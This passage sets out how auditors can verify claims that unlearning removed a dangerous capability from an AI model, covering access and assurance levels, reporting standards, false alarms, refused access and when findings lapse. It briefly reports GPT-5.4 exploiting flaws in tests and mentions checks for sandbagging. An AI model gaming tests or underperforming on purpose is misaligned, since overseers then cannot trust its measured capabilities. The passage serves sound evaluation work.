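AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of them is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but the standard doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. The wording of a removal claim could determine which kind is needed. Text access may be enough to assess whether customers can get help by asking for it, but assessing how much it would cost to restore the capability requires at least a fine-tuning endpoint.

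*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. They are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3, but the levels don't correspond. For example, AAL-1 includes logits, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. The last column of the table applies the assurance levels to the four findings above.

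| Level | Time and typical access | Strongest finding that supports removal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with logits, chains of thought and the option to switch off filters | The assessor did not find the capability with these methods and this budget |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer; grey-box access, the ability to remove all safeguards, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | Short retraining did not restore it, if the access includes fine-tuning |
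| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring | Restoring it cost about as much as teaching it, if a suitable comparison model exists |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The same, with strong protection against a developer that tries to deceive the auditors |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", which states the time and access before the result. They also warn that an audit at this level can't detect capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation. Suppressed knowledge often requires it.

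The assurance levels mainly measure how much an auditor has to rely on the company's own statements, so a higher level doesn't always mean a better test of removal. An audit team could spend months reading logs and interviewing staff without retraining the model, while an assessor with a fine-tuning endpoint might disprove the claim of removal in an afternoon. A report should therefore give both the assurance level and the finding.

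An assessor can also check whether a developer followed its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, published in 2025, distinguishes reviews of whether a company complies with its safety framework from reviews of whether the framework is adequate. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran its unlearning procedure as planned, but the knowledge it was meant to remove could still come back after 16 steps of fine-tuning.

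Reporting standards cover what to publish alongside the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the exact version of the model, human scores on the same test, and any differences in how people and the model took it. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators also state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. A test that represents a curious customer supports a much narrower removal claim than one that represents a well-funded attacker.

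OpenAI has a longer list, which includes the tools, the safeguards, the number of attempts, the cost, and the checks for refusals, cheating and sandbagging. It also says that if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should call it a lower bound. In one set of UK AISI hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still improving at the end. The same rule also suits retraining. If a model's biology score is still rising at step 256, the assessor should write that 256 steps had not yet restored the capability.

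These lists were not written for verifying removal, so an assessor has to add the model's score from before the removal and the amount of training needed to teach the capability to a model that never had it. Defining the capability before testing also helps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends this because the definition limits what anyone can later claim. If the assessor defines the capability as answering exam questions about viruses, a low score doesn't show that the model can't plan experiments with them.

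### Errors in both directions

An assessor can wrongly report that a capability has been removed, or wrongly accuse a developer of only hiding it. The second error is most likely when retraining produces the capability and there is no comparison model. UK AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning. If fine-tuning produces a capability in a model trained on filtered data, it most likely taught the model something new, unless the filter let some of the material through.

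Without a comparison, the report could read: "Fine-tuning on 128 examples produced the capability. We can't tell whether the fine-tuning restored old knowledge or taught the model something new." This still warns people who might rely on the model, without accusing the developer of anything the assessor can't show.

Cheating can cause false alarms too. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes the model had obtained by exploiting flaws in the tests. If an assessor retrains a model that has supposedly lost its hacking skill and its score jumps, the model may have relearned how to break into computers, or it may have found a file containing the answers, so someone has to read the successful attempts before counting them.

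Wrongly reporting that knowledge has been removed can do more lasting harm than wrongly reporting that it is hidden. A developer who is wrongly told that knowledge is hidden may spend months improving its unlearning method when it should have restricted fine-tuning. That wastes money, and the accusation may damage the developer's reputation, but a later correction can repair much of the harm. A developer who is wrongly told that the knowledge is gone may publish the weights, which it cannot take back. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence of removal before an open release than for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time reduces both kinds of error, because the assessor can repeat tests that gave surprising results.

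### When the developer refuses access

In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

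According to eWeek, Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, and ITPro reports that Mythos has relaxed safeguards. If an assessor with access only to Fable found a dangerous skill, Mythos would almost certainly have it too. But the assessor couldn't conclude anything about Mythos from not finding the skill, because Fable's safeguards might be the reason it didn't appear.

When a developer refuses a request, the report should state what the assessor asked for, what reason the developer gave and which check the assessor had to skip. For example, the report could say, "We asked to fine-tune the model. The developer refused because of the risk to its weights, so we did not test whether retraining restores the capability." The refusal is not evidence that the capability remains, since the developer may have had a good reason for it.

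An assessor who lacks some of this access can often make a narrower claim. Without a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the assessor can report only what customers can get from the product. Without the comparison model, the assessor can report how the model responded to retraining, but not how that compares with learning the subject for the first time.

Sometimes no narrower claim would be useful. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights and won't let anyone retrain it first, a favourable report on text prompts would reassure people even though nobody had tested whether retraining could restore the capability. The assessor should then decline to give a verdict on removal and explain why. The same applies if the contract forbids any mention of requests the developer refused, because readers would assume that the assessor had run every important check.

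### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds. They warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of developers' safety arguments are assessments at one point in time and may miss later changes to the system.

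If an assessor finds the capability in version 3.2, later versions don't change that finding. But a failure to find or restore the capability may not hold for the next version. Even a routine update can bring the capability back, since training on harmless text has restored suppressed knowledge in experiments. After each update, the assessor needs to repeat at least the most informative tests before anyone applies the old result to the new version.

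A finding can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. If the developer adds a fine-tuning endpoint, a report based on text prompts no longer covers everything customers can do. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, testing with a few short fine-tuning runs is no longer enough either, because anyone who has the weights can train the model for as long as they like.

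New recovery methods are harder to keep track of, since they may come from researchers unaware of the assessment. When one appears, as it did for RMU within months, every favourable finding about a model with the same kind of unlearning needs to be reviewed. Better public training data causes a different problem. If somebody publishes an excellent set of lessons on the forbidden subject, both the unlearned model and the never-taught one might learn it in 100 steps instead of 10,000. The developer's claim of removal may still be correct, but the removal no longer offers much protection.

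The developer should agree to tell the assessor about changes to the model and to who can use it, and the assessor should mark the published report when it lapses. A fixed end date helps in case nobody notices a change. The report could end with a notice like this:

> This finding applies to version 3.2 with text access only. It lapses if the developer retrains the model, offers fine-tuning or loses control of the weights, or if anyone publishes a way to reverse this type of unlearning with fewer resources. Otherwise it expires six months after publication.
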